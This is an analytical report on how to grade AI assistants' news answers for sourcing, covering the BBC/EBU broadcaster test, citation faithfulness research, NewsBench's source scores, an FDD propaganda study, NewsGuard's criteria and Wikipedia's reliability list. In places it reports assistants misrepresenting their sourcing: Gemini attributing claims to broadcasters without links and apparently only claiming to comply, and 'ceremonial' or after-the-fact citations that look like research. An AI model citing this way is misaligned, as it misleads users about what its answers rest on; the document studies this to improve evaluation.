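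Much of the gap between 30 to 46 percent and 74 to 86 percent probably comes from the scoring. Vykopal and colleagues accepted support from any page that the answer cited, while the lower range counts only the citation next to the claim. They also switched on web search for every question and used claims on which fact-checkers had already published articles. The looser rule favors assistants that cite many sources, such as GPT-5, which cited an average of 20 per conversation. The stricter rule is closer to what a reader needs, because a claim is hardly traceable if the reader has to open all 20 sources to find the right one.

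The user's attitude made almost no difference to support. GPT-5 scored 84 percent with users who wanted to check the claim and 85 percent with users who believed it. This is encouraging, because people of different politics are supposed to share the standard.

But support doesn't measure whether the cited page is reliable, so an answer that accurately summarizes a propaganda site gets full marks. Vykopal and colleagues used an outside website's ratings of outlets to identify unreliable sources. Qwen Chat seldom cited them, but in answers that cited at least one, about 60 percent of the factual statements rested on such sources.

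### The broadcasters' test

In one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news questions, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. The questions came from what audiences had searched for, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organized the test and published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*.

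The broadcasters collected the answers between May 24 and June 10, 2025. 271 of their journalists graded 2,709 answers to these core questions without being told which assistant had written them. They rated each answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each of five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, context and added slant. An answer with no direct link to a source automatically counted as having a significant sourcing issue.

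Sourcing was the biggest problem. The journalists found significant sourcing issues in 31 percent of the answers overall, with 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent for both Copilot and Perplexity. Much of the overall figure comes from Gemini, which wrote 483 of the 848 answers with these issues. Without Gemini, the figure drops to 18 percent.

Gemini gave no direct link in 42 percent of its answers. In 54 percent, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or unverifiable, typically a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with no link to RTVE, the Spanish broadcaster. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of its answers.

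The test may have encouraged the second habit by starting every question with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The BBC/EBU team suspects that Gemini only claimed to comply. People who don't ask for a particular broadcaster might see less of this. But many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites and lifted the blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to these sources than usual.

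The graders also had an interest in the results. They worked for organizations that want AI companies to link to them prominently and to ask before using their material, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which supplied two of the 22 teams, is among the Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI. This is a reason to be wary of borderline verdicts. For example, some of the broadcasters complained that assistants relied on Wikipedia, and CBC would prefer them to go directly to public broadcasters and other media. The graders' interest is a much weaker reason to doubt the gap between Gemini and the others, because they weren't told which assistant wrote each answer, and anyone can check whether a link is missing.

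The share of answers with significant sourcing issues also varied between broadcasters, from 14 to 51 percent. Assistants may be worse in some languages. They left out links less often in English, for instance. But the BBC/EBU team accepts that some of the variation probably comes from journalists interpreting the grading scale differently, despite shared training materials.

These findings describe models that are now several generations old. When the report came out, the EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still relying on the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The journalists' comments help explain the delay, since some said they needed several hours to check a single answer.

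### Did Elon Musk make a Nazi salute?

One answer from the test shows how many things can stop a reader from tracing a claim. On June 4, 2025, Radio France asked Gemini, in French, whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France sources. The question referred to a gesture Musk made at a rally for Donald Trump's inauguration.

Gemini replied that, according to Radio France, Musk had allegedly made the salute. It named a Radio France segment and gave a link, but the link led to a video from the British newspaper The Telegraph. The video contained none of the information in the answer. A grader who checked only that the answer had a source and that the link opened would have passed it.

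The Radio France segment exists, but it is satire. Gemini presented a lewd joke about Musk's right arm as reporting and added words to another line from the sketch. Its version was close enough to the real transcript to suggest that it had access to the text, even though its link pointed elsewhere.

Gemini also wrote that the gesture was part of Musk's "appeals" to white supremacist, antisemitic and conspiracy-minded communities. It credited this claim to a Wikipedia page but didn't link to it. The page attributes the claim to "some media outlets" and refers to a paywalled article in the French newspaper Le Monde. A reader who finds the page but doesn't subscribe to Le Monde still won't know who first made the claim.

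A grader can find every one of these faults without deciding what Musk meant by the gesture. This is the strongest argument for tracing as a standard, because people who disagree completely about Musk could agree that the link goes to the wrong newspaper. But graders can easily slip from judging the sourcing to judging the claim itself. The Radio France journalist who graded the answer complained that Gemini "conveys false information" under the broadcaster's name. Tracing the sources proves this if "false" refers to what Radio France had reported, but not if it refers to the salute, because a true claim can have a bad source.

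When a source is paywalled, whether the claim is traceable depends on the reader, since someone who subscribes to Le Monde can trace it and someone who doesn't may not be able to. A rule against paywalled sources would solve this, but it would also push assistants toward free outlets, which are often free because a government or the public pays for them. Al Jazeera is free to read, and so are most of the broadcasters that graded the test. The rule could therefore easily favor one side, even though its wording is neutral.

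The original is also hard to find when outlets republish each other's work. A toolkit that the BBC/EBU team published with the report lists misattributed syndicated material as a sourcing fault. If an assistant credits a news agency's story to two broadcasters that carried it, the reader will mistake one report for two independent ones, which is the error Goldman warned against.

### Citations that came afterwards

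Graders can't easily tell whether an answer depended on the page it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. The model can answer "Berlin" from its training, then find a document containing that answer and cite it. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it isn't faithful, because the answer didn't depend on the document. This is usually called post-rationalization.

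Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, looked for it with an improved version of a test from the same earlier work. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of its sentences and paste them onto the end of a passage that it didn't cite for that sentence.
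3. They ask again and see whether the citation moves.

In one case the question was who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

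The citation moved for 14, 9 and 15 percent of the claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3 percent in a set based on other web pages. The pasted words were responsible, since without them the model receives exactly the same text as before and gives the same answer with the same citation. The researchers also tested three versions of the model that other groups had trained to search by rewarding correct answers. These were no more faithful, which makes sense because the reward doesn't depend on the citations.

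A citation that moves shows that the model is matching words rather than meaning when it cites, but not that it ignored the Ledger passage the first time. The test used small models, with 7 billion parameters, and the large commercial assistants may behave differently. Researchers outside the companies can't easily run the same test on those assistants, because they don't control which pages the assistants' own search returns.

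Even so, commercial products show signs of the problem. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, described "ceremonial citations," which give an impression of research but don't support the claims. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, the answer listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three. The others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. A grader can catch this padding because the page is irrelevant, but would see nothing unusual about a relevant page that the assistant added after writing its answer.

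Assistants also use pages they don't cite. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited about 13 percent of the pages it retrieved and Grok less than 2 percent. The claims that Amani and colleagues could match only to uncited pages may well have come from those pages, although a model could also have learned the same facts in training.

Readers who only want to check a fact have little reason to care how an assistant chose its links, because a page that supports the claim is evidence either way. It matters much more to someone judging whether the assistant is one-sided. Suppose ChatGPT had taken its account of the Iran war from Al Jazeera, then added links to Reuters and the BBC wherever they agreed. The answer would have had the same slant, but a grader who checked the variety of its sources would have praised it. On a contested topic, somebody has published a page supporting almost any claim,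 so an assistant can decide what to write first, find citations afterward, and still have perfect citation precision and recall.

Companies could help by letting graders see every page the assistant retrieved, which would reveal sources it read but didn't mention. But this wouldn't show which pages changed the answer. To find that out, someone has to remove a page and ask the question again, and for now only the companies can do that properly.

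### Where the grader's own views come in

Checking whether an answer gives its sources takes more judgment than checking whether a link works, because the grader first has to decide which statements need a source. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic." A grader could instead excuse common knowledge, as Gemini did when it told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Türkiye's status with the EU was too widely known to need a link. Few people would argue about Türkiye, but on contested topics each side has its own common knowledge. A grader who thinks everybody knows Iran wants a nuclear weapon will not notice that a sentence saying so has no source. The stricter rule is safer on these topics, even if it is pedantic and clutters answers with citations.

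Most of the remaining problems involve paraphrase. In the broadcasters' test, Perplexity wrote that Tagesschau, a German news program, "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal." Journalists at ARD, which produces the program, reported that the cited page did not describe it that way. If the page doesn't discuss how Orbán governs, nobody will dispute the journalists' finding. But suppose a page described his government tightening its control over the courts and the press without using the word "authoritarian." Orbán's critics and supporters could apply the same test honestly and still disagree, because his critics would call the word a fair summary and his supporters would say the assistant had made it up.

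The Iran war raises the same difficulty. Suppose a page quotes Rubio's argument that Iran would hit American bases after an Israeli attack, and the assistant cites that page to support the sentence "Iran was about to attack American forces." Graders who disagree about what counts as an imminent threat will probably disagree about whether the page supports the sentence.

It is hard to know how often this happens. Amani and colleagues had people check a random sample of their AI judge's verdicts on support, and the people agreed with 93 percent of them. Some agreement would occur by chance. Two graders who each marked 80 percent of claims as supported at random would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). More importantly, the claims came from everyday conversations, where loaded words are presumably rare. The 100-claim study did use disputed topics, but a single AI judge decided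 what counted as support, so the study can't show whether a critic and a supporter of the same politician would have agreed.

Graders could avoid many of these disputes by counting a page as support for a sentence only if it contains the same statement in the same or obviously equivalent words. But this would give assistants an incentive to copy. In the 2023 test, people found the answers with the most accurate citations the least helpful. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was because some of the search tools copied or closely paraphrased their sources, whether or not the text was relevant.

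As a compromise, graders could read narrowly only where the wording is part of the dispute. Two graders with opposing politics could check whether the cited page supports the same sentence. If both say it doesn't, the answer loses the mark. If they disagree, the assistant has probably used a contested word in its own voice, and it should have quoted the page instead.

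## Deciding which sources count as reliable

A page can support a claim word for word and still be unreliable, so graders also need a way to rate the source itself. They can judge it by its type, its publisher's practices and record, or its independence.

Judging a source by its **type** requires the least knowledge. A grader can usually recognize a court ruling, a journal article or a Reddit post without knowing anything about the subject. But to rank the types, somebody has to decide that journal articles are right more often than newspapers, and newspapers more often than Reddit posts. This ranking is sensible but has many exceptions, because the quality of a source depends on the claim. A transcript of Rubio's remarks is the best possible source for what Rubio said about Iran and a much weaker one for what Iran was planning, so a grader would be wrong to give it the same mark for both.

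A newspaper's practices and its record are separate tests of reliability. Anyone can check whether it names its reporters, discloses its owner and publishes corrections. To find out how often it publishes falsehoods, a grader has to know which of its stories were false, so on contested topics the grader can count only stories that have since been shown to be true or false.

To judge a source's **independence**, the grader has to know who owns it, who funds it, who appoints the editor, and what happens to journalists who annoy the owner. Ownership is often on public record, but interference is harder to detect because it usually happens in private. Owners other than governments can also have interests to protect, so a newspaper whose owner sells missiles may be as compromised on war as a state broadcaster.

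### How NewsBench scores a source

NewsBench, Forum AI's test of AI answers about news and politics, grades sources by type and by independence from governments. Wilde and colleagues built it from 3,135 prompts. They took 1,500 from Reddit and other places where people discuss politics, keeping the original phrasing. Experts wrote 750 to test for rare but important failures, and the remaining 885 are synthetic and fill gaps in coverage. About a third of the prompts concern current events, and Forum AI refreshes roughly 500 every month.

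The standards come from senior practitioners, including journalists, intelligence professionals and government leaders, who explain in interviews how they judge political information. Specialists, such as an investigative journalist who has covered one beat for decades, then apply the written standards to real AI answers. If two specialists disagree about an answer, a senior expert decides. Forum AI then sets up AI judges, compares their verdicts with the specialists' labels, and rewrites the judges' instructions where the two differ most.

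NewsBench also grades factual accuracy and neutrality. The source score works like this:

1. A language model lists the sources that an answer cites.
2. An AI judge based on GPT-5.2 assigns each source to one of six types: primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial content or informal.
3. The judge also flags any media organization whose editorial independence is "compromised by state control."
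4. A fixed formula turns the types and flags into a score from 0 to 100.

Wilde and colleagues don't give the scoring formula, so an outsider can't work out how many points a flag deducts. They leave answers without citations out of the score instead of giving them zero, so an assistant could raise its average by citing nothing when it has only weak sources. The score also has no penalty yet for invented sources. Forum AI plans to add one, but until then an invented journal article could count as scholarly.

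The score doesn't depend on an outlet's record. Newspapers and magazines count as journalistic whether they are careful or careless, left-wing or right-wing. Forum AI therefore avoids many arguments about whether Fox News is more reliable than MSNBC, but the score can't help a reader decide which of two newspapers to believe. The main judgment about particular outlets that remains in the score is whether they are under state control, which isn't easy to decide.

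### Who counts as state-controlled

Wilde and colleagues flag RT, CGTN, Xinhua and Al Jazeera, for example. They don't flag the BBC, NPR, PBS or Deutsche Welle, which they describe as state-funded but editorially independent. They also don't flag government websites that publish official records.

RT, CGTN and Xinhua are the easy cases. RT is the Russian government's international broadcaster, CGTN is China's, and Xinhua is China's official news agency. Few people outside those governments would call any of them independent. The best argument against flagging them is that the flag applies no matter what claim they are cited for. Xinhua is an excellent source for the Chinese government's position on Taiwan, and a historian would readily cite it for that, but an assistant that did the same would be citing a flagged source.

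Al Jazeera's reliability is harder to judge. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) makes the case against the network. It was published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran and strongly supports Israel. A former emir of Qatar founded Al Jazeera, members of the ruling family run it, and the Qatari government provides most of its money, although the network is technically a private foundation. Freedom House, an American group that rates countries on political freedom, calls Qatar's media environment "Not Free." In 2018, 19 members of Congress from both parties asked the Justice Department to look into whether Al Jazeera had to register as a foreign agent.

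These facts about Al Jazeera's owner and country show that Qatar could control its coverage, but not how often it does. Al Jazeera has always said it is editorially independent, and it reports on many places where Qatar has little at stake. A narrower flag would apply only where the controlling state has an interest in the story, so it would cover Al Jazeera's reporting on Qatar but not most of its reporting on Taiwan.

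It would presumably fail on the Iran war too. Qatar had a great deal to lose, since it hosts a large American air base and shares an enormous gas field with Iran. But it isn't obvious which way those interests would slant the reporting, because one ties Qatar to the United States and the other to Iran. Readers who see a flag learn that a source may be compromised but not in which direction, and on this war even an expert might struggle to work that out.

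There are arguments for flagging outlets that go unflagged, such as the BBC and Deutsche Welle. The British government chooses the BBC's chair, negotiates its license fee and pays for part of its World Service. Germany's federal budget funds Deutsche Welle directly, which makes it more like Al Jazeera than the BBC is. Defenders of both outlets say that the law protects their editors and that the editors regularly publish stories their governments dislike. FDD accepts this defense of the BBC.

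Congress canceled federal funding for public broadcasting in July 2025, after President Trump had accused NPR and PBS of bias, so "state-funded" no longer describes them well. A government that controlled their coverage would have had little reason to cut them off, which supports Forum AI's decision. The cut also shows how a government can punish a broadcaster that depends on its money. Conservatives who distrust NPR mostly object to its politics, and a flag for state control doesn't address that complaint.

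The flag depends on whether an outlet can defy the government that pays for it. To judge this, graders have to know about a country's laws, courts and past quarrels with journalists. All four unflagged examples are from Western democracies, and none of the flagged ones are. That may be correct, because democracies generally protect journalists better, but a reader in Doha could reasonably suspect that the flag measures friendliness to Washington. Forum AI could address this suspicion by publishing its verdicts on more awkward cases, such as Voice of America, which the US government owns but a law is supposed to protect from political interference.

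In the companion paper, Goldfarb and colleagues describe the same flag but name only RT, CGTN and Xinhua as examples of state-controlled outlets. The list isn't meant to be complete, so the omission of Al Jazeera may not be significant. But it makes the standard look less controversial than it is, because Al Jazeera is the one flagged outlet that many informed people would defend. Two readers could both approve of the rule as written and still disagree about whether to apply it to Al Jazeera, which is its most important application.

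### What the AI agents did not guess

Another experiment by Goldfarb and colleagues gives a rough sense of how much the experts' rules add to the bare idea of source quality. They asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to write their own rules for grading sources. Each agent received a short description of the task and some sample questions, answers and citations, but no expert labels. It built a judge, looked at the results and revised the judge once. Both agents produced scales from 1 to 5, but the scales differed.

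The researchers then checked whether each judge identified the same bad sources as the experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge with expert guidance scored 0.79, Codex scored 0.30 and Claude Code scored 0.03. If, for example, the experts and a judge each called 20 percent of sources bad, they would agree on 68 percent of sources by chance. The three kappas would then correspond to agreement on about 93, 78 and 69 percent.

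Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that experts draw tacit distinctions that are difficult to infer from a task description and examples. This is probably part of the explanation, but their definition of a bad source also matters. It covers commercial content, informal sources, state-controlled outlets and sources outside their core area of competence. An agent that rated a well-researched company report or Al Jazeera highly would have counted as wrong even if it had all the facts about them right, because it applied a different standard of quality.

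So the experiment can't show whether the unguided agents disagreed with the experts or just didn't know their definition. Nobody had told the agents the definition, whereas Forum AI had developed the guided judge to reproduce the experts' labels. Giving the agents the written standards without the labels would be more informative. If their scores rose to nearly 0.79, the main obstacle was that they didn't know the rules. If their scores stayed low, the experts know something that they haven't managed to write down. Goldfarb and colleagues plan further tests of what the expert input contributes.

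Either result alone suggests that "use reliable sources" has no single obvious meaning, since two capable agents should otherwise have come close to it on their own. They did better at ranking sources from best to worst, where Codex's order had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' and Claude Code's 0.27, compared with 0.76 for the guided judge. But much of the standard evidently consists of the experts' own choices, such as treating commercial content as bad but not think tank reports. Most of these choices have nothing to do with Iran or abortion, so they don't turn the source score into a test of conclusions. The decision to flag Al Jazeera comes much closer to doing so, because the network's reporting is itself part of the dispute on Middle Eastern questions.

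Expert guidance helped less with whole answers. The guided judge's overall sourcing scores correlated at only 0.37 with the experts' scores and were off by an average of about 13 points, compared with 28 or 29 for the unguided judges. That error is still larger than the gap between the best and worst of the four assistants that Forum AI has ranked. Random errors would largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but a consistent mistake about one type of source would not, and it would hurt whichever assistant cited that type most.

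### Propaganda in 57 percent of answers

Which outlets a study calls state-controlled can change its result. FDD asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions each on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the tension between China and Taiwan. A third of the questions were neutral and the rest favored one side. Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources." FDD collected the answers between October 1 and November 12, 2025, and reported that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57 percent of them.

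FDD's regional experts decided by hand which outlets were state-aligned. Their list overlaps with Forum AI's examples but is much broader. It includes Al Arabiya and Arab News from Saudi Arabia, Al-Ahram from Egypt and Channel News Asia from Singapore. It also includes Chinese embassies, consulates and the foreign ministry, which are not media outlets. One of FDD's neutral questions was "What is China's position on the Ukraine war?" The Chinese foreign ministry is the obvious source for an answer, but FDD would have counted a citation to it as propaganda. Forum AI, which exempts official records, might have allowed the same citation.

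The classification of Al Jazeera affects the result most. FDD counted 228 citations of it, more than of any other source except Wikipedia and Congress.gov. If each assistant answered all 180 questions, there were 540 answers, and the 57 percent that cited an outlet on FDD's list come to about 308. At most 228 of those can have cited Al Jazeera, so at least 80, or about 15 percent of all answers, cited only other outlets on the list. Someone who accepts the rest of FDD's list but considers Al Jazeera independent would get a figure between 15 and 57 percent, depending on how often Al Jazeera appeared alongside other listed outlets.

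Some of FDD's findings hold under almost any definition of a reliable source. Pravda, a network of sites that launder Russian government stories, and TASS, the Russian state news agency, appeared in answers to 20 percent of the neutral questions about Ukraine. Claude cited Pravda for casualty figures, although Pravda was not among the first 100 Google results for the same question. The assistants cited Al Jazeera in answers to 65 percent of the Gaza questions that FDD slanted toward Israel, which suggests that they weren't choosing the outlet to please the user.

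FDD's best-known complaint is that these sources distort the facts, but its example supports that complaint less well. Asked which parts of Gaza were under Israeli military control, ChatGPT said more than 50 percent of the territory. It linked to an Al Jazeera headline about 70 percent and to a Palestinian site that gave 81 percent. FDD blames the sources for the mismatch, but the three numbers measured different things, because the Al Jazeera figure was for "no-go zones" and the 81 percent included land under displacement orders. ChatGPT's mistake was citing sources that didn't support its claim. Banning Al Jazeera wouldn't fix this, since ChatGPT would make the same mistake if it cited a Reuters story about no-go zones for a claim about military control.

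The results also depended on how FDD reached the assistants. Most people use an app or a website, but researchers often send questions through an API, which lets software query the model directly. When FDD used APIs, the share of neutral Gaza questions that led to Al Jazeera fell from 70 to 45 percent, and citations of Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency fell from 14 to 2. FDD couldn't explain the gap. Wilde and colleagues collected all their NewsBench answers through APIs, so their source scores may be higher than the answers ordinary users see would earn. The models have changed since 2025 and the gap may have changed too, but Forum AI could easily check a sample.

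### Can the models tell?

Graders can't simply ask language models which outlets are reliable. FDD tried a version of this by giving several models the full list of outlets from its study and asking which were state-aligned, and the models made repeated mistakes. Claude missed Press TV, which the Iranian state owns, and WAFA, the news agency of the Palestinian Authority. It also named Prensa Latina, Cuba's state news agency, which wasn't on the list.

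Claude was plainly wrong to miss Press TV. Its failure to pick out the Palestine Chronicle, which FDD describes as having links to Hamas and Iran, is more debatable. Even if FDD is right, links to a government are different from government ownership or editorial control. The test uses FDD's classification as the answer key, so any disagreement counts as the model's mistake. The same was true for the unguided agents in Forum AI's experiment.

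These are small tests of whether models share one organization's judgments, and FDD gives examples of the mistakes but no error rate. Still, they suggest that a developer shouldn't rely on a model's unaided opinion of an outlet. Forum AI's judge matched the experts' state-control flags almost perfectly once it had their guidance. So a model can apply a standard that people have worked out, but people still have to decide how to classify outlets such as Al Jazeera.

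### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018 by the journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz, rates news sites by their practices and record. Its analysts, who are trained journalists, give each site a score out of 100 on the nine criteria in NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026. A site gets all the points for a criterion or none. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how much each criterion depends on knowing what is true.

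| Criterion | Points | Does the analyst have to judge what is true? |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 | Yes |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Mostly |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 | Partly |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 | Seldom |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Often |
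| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | No |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 | No |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 | No |
| Names its writers and gives information about them | 5 | No |

NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical and points out that there is no liberal or conservative way to have a transparent process for posting corrections. That is true of the corrections criterion, worth 12.5 points, but less obviously true of the one for not publishing false content, worth 22. To award those 22 points, an analyst has to decide which stories were false, and on a contested topic that is a judgment about content.

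A site can also lose points more than once for a single decision about truth. Suppose an analyst concludes that a site has seriously misled its readers about a vaccine. The site fails a criterion worth 22 points. NewsGuard lists that failure as one reason to fail a site on responsible reporting too, which would take off another 18 points and bring the score down to 60. If the editors still believe their stories, they won't correct them, and leaving significant falsehoods uncorrected can take off 12.5 more. The site would then have 47.5 points, in the band that NewsGuard labels "Proceed with Caution," even if it is completely open about its owners, advertisers and writers.

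NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear, credible evidence contradicts it, so that a careful, reasonable person would be unlikely to make it. A site should therefore not lose points for arguing one side of a question when the evidence is divided. Analysts also contact a site before publishing a failing mark and include its reply, and senior editors and both chief executives review every rating. These safeguards make careless ratings less likely, but they don't help when the site and the analyst disagree about whether the evidence is clear.

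NewsGuard has no separate criterion for state ownership. Its rule on financing requires outlets to disclose their owners, and a government outlet that accurately quotes its owner's false claims without challenging them can lose the 22 points, especially if it has no charter to protect its independence. NewsGuard thus treats state control mainly as a reason to look harder at what an outlet publishes. Al Jazeera could earn a good score from NewsGuard by reporting well, whereas Forum AI's flag applies to every Al Jazeera story regardless of quality. NewsGuard's approach is fairer to good journalists at state-owned outlets, but it requires far more work and far more decisions about what is true.

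Even the simple criteria can have uneven effects. NewsGuard takes points off sites that don't name their reporters, but some newsrooms withhold names because a government might arrest the reporters. NewsGuard admits that an otherwise excellent site in such a country will score 95 instead of 100, and calls this a weakness of its system. The rule is neutrally worded and has a good reason behind it, but it lowers scores where honest reporting is most dangerous.

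### The charge of bias

Conservative critics say that NewsGuard favors established newspapers and marks down outlets on the right. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, reports that Breitbart published several articles criticizing NewsGuard after receiving a poor rating. Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, wrote in 2024 that NewsGuard "seems to give a free pass" to major left-leaning outlets. NewsGuard denies this, saying that its criteria are public and apolitical and that outlets across the political spectrum have criticized and sued it over low ratings.

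Neither argument tells us much about whether the ratings are biased. A fair rater could anger outlets on both sides, but so could one that is harder on the right and occasionally harsh to the left. Lower average scores for conservative sites wouldn't prove bias either, because the difference in quality might be real, as in the example of the polluted rivers. To test for bias, someone would have to take stories whose truth is now settled, count each outlet's errors without looking at its rating, and see whether left- and right-leaning sites with similar error rates get similar scores.

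Readers can at least examine individual ratings, since NewsGuard publishes its reasons and evidence for each criterion. A critic who thinks a rating is unfair can dispute the story that the analyst called false. The argument will then be about content, but about one identifiable claim instead of the outlet's general reputation.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

Ferguson's complaint has become a legal dispute. In November 2024 he wrote that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media, possibly violating competition law. Advertisers use the company's ratings to decide which sites to avoid, so a low score can cost an outlet money. In May 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC ordered NewsGuard to hand over records going back to 2018, including its methods and communications, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records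 from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson describes the investigation as one into possible boycotts and other collusion.

NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages and then sued the FTC in February 2026, calling the demand retaliation for its journalism. It also objected to a condition, placed by the FTC on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard's services. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) connects the FTC's action to complaints from Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster. Techdirt openly sides with NewsGuard, and no court has established the connection.

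In April 2026 the FTC and a group of states took action against what the FTC called collusion between the country's largest advertising agencies (FTC, 2026). Three more agency groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, agreed to settle. They may not direct an advertiser's money according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The next day the FTC dropped its demand for NewsGuard's records and told the court that the settlement had removed the need for them. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made its position worse by closing off more customers.

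Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but left the company free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on October 6, 2026, and the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC had caused, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. The appeal still appears undecided as of early December.

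None of this shows whether the ratings are biased, since agencies could organize an illegal boycott around fair ratings and a company may legally publish unfair ones. The settlement's wording matters for process standards because it puts an agency's view of whether an outlet follows journalistic standards in the same category as its view of whether the news is true. Defenders of process standards hope that people who disagree about the news can still agree about good journalism, but in this dispute a government agency has treated ratings of journalistic practice as another contested opinion, and the company that sells them is defending them as speech.

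### Wikipedia's list

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have repeatedly debated. The main ratings are "generally reliable," "no consensus," "generally unreliable" and "deprecated," which means that editors should almost never cite the source. Editors decide the ratings through open discussion, and whoever closes a major discussion is supposed to weigh the arguments, not just count votes. Editors consider a source's practices, record and independence together.

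The list has an advantage over a single score because its ratings can vary by topic. Editors have treated Fox News as generally unreliable on politics and science but not on everything else. They have long rated Al Jazeera generally reliable, with a note that some editors consider it partisan on the Arab-Israeli conflict. People who have thought about which sources are reliable still disagree. An answer that relied entirely on Al Jazeera would draw a state-control flag from Forum AI and count as propaganda in FDD's study, but its source would be acceptable by Wikipedia's standards.

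The accusations against Wikipedia resemble those against NewsGuard. FDD cites an investigation by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that fights antisemitism, which reported that at least 30 editors had worked together to manipulate coverage of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It also quotes Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, who says that anonymous editors with an ideology have "captured" the site. The ADL has its own grievance, since Wikipedia's editors had rated it generally unreliable on that conflict in 2024. FDD calls the editorial process opaque, which is fair with regard to the editors' identities, but anyone can read their discussions and argue for a different rating.

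These ratings affect AI answers even if no assistant consults the list. Wikipedia was the most cited source in FDD's study, with 556 citations, and 80 percent of the questions led to at least one Wikipedia citation. The editors' decisions about which outlets to trust determine what goes into those articles, and the assistants then repeat it and cite Wikipedia as the source.

### Who lets the assistants in

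An assistant can cite only pages it can open, so its source score depends partly on publishers' decisions about access. Al Jazeera has no paywall, doesn't block the main search bots, and has more than a million free articles in its archive. FDD thinks this is why assistants cite Al Jazeera so often. Many Western newspapers charge readers, and many also block AI companies. FDD cites research by BuzzStream, a public relations software company, which found that 71 percent of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages to answer questions.

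FDD's further claim that newspapers do this because the leading AI companies don't pay for access is too sweeping. OpenAI signed licensing deals with News Corp, the Financial Times and several other publishers in 2023 and 2024, though The New York Times has sued OpenAI instead. Such deals can change which sources an assistant can use without changing how it judges them. If graders give high marks for citing newspapers that charge for access, a company that can afford the licenses will outscore a smaller one whose model chooses just as carefully among the pages it can open.

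Paywalls and blocks probably don't fully explain why assistants cite Al Jazeera so often. FDD found that assistants cited it far less through the API than through the apps, although the same newspapers were presumably blocking both. FDD also didn't compare outlets that block assistants with similar outlets that don't. Researchers could test FDD's explanation by following newspapers that sign a license or lift a block to see whether assistants then cite them more and Al Jazeera less.

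An answer about the Iran war that relies only on Al Jazeera, a Qatari network, is equally narrow whether the assistant ignored Reuters or couldn't open it, so graders should give it the same mark in both cases. But if Al Jazeera's report was the only one the assistant could read, a better method of selecting sources won't help. The developer needs to negotiate access with publishers, and in the meantime the assistant should tell the user that it found only one report.

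## Timeliness: is the answer right for the day it was given?

A page from a trusted publisher can still mislead if it is old. On May 28, 2025, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT who the pope was, and ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April. The same answer would have been correct six weeks earlier. A timely answer can still be inaccurate, for example if it repeats that day's official death toll and the officials have miscounted.

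The BBC/EBU test of news answers found many outdated facts. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office. When asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 vote instead of the one held a month before the question. These mistakes are easy to grade because nobody seriously disputes who holds the office or when the vote took place.

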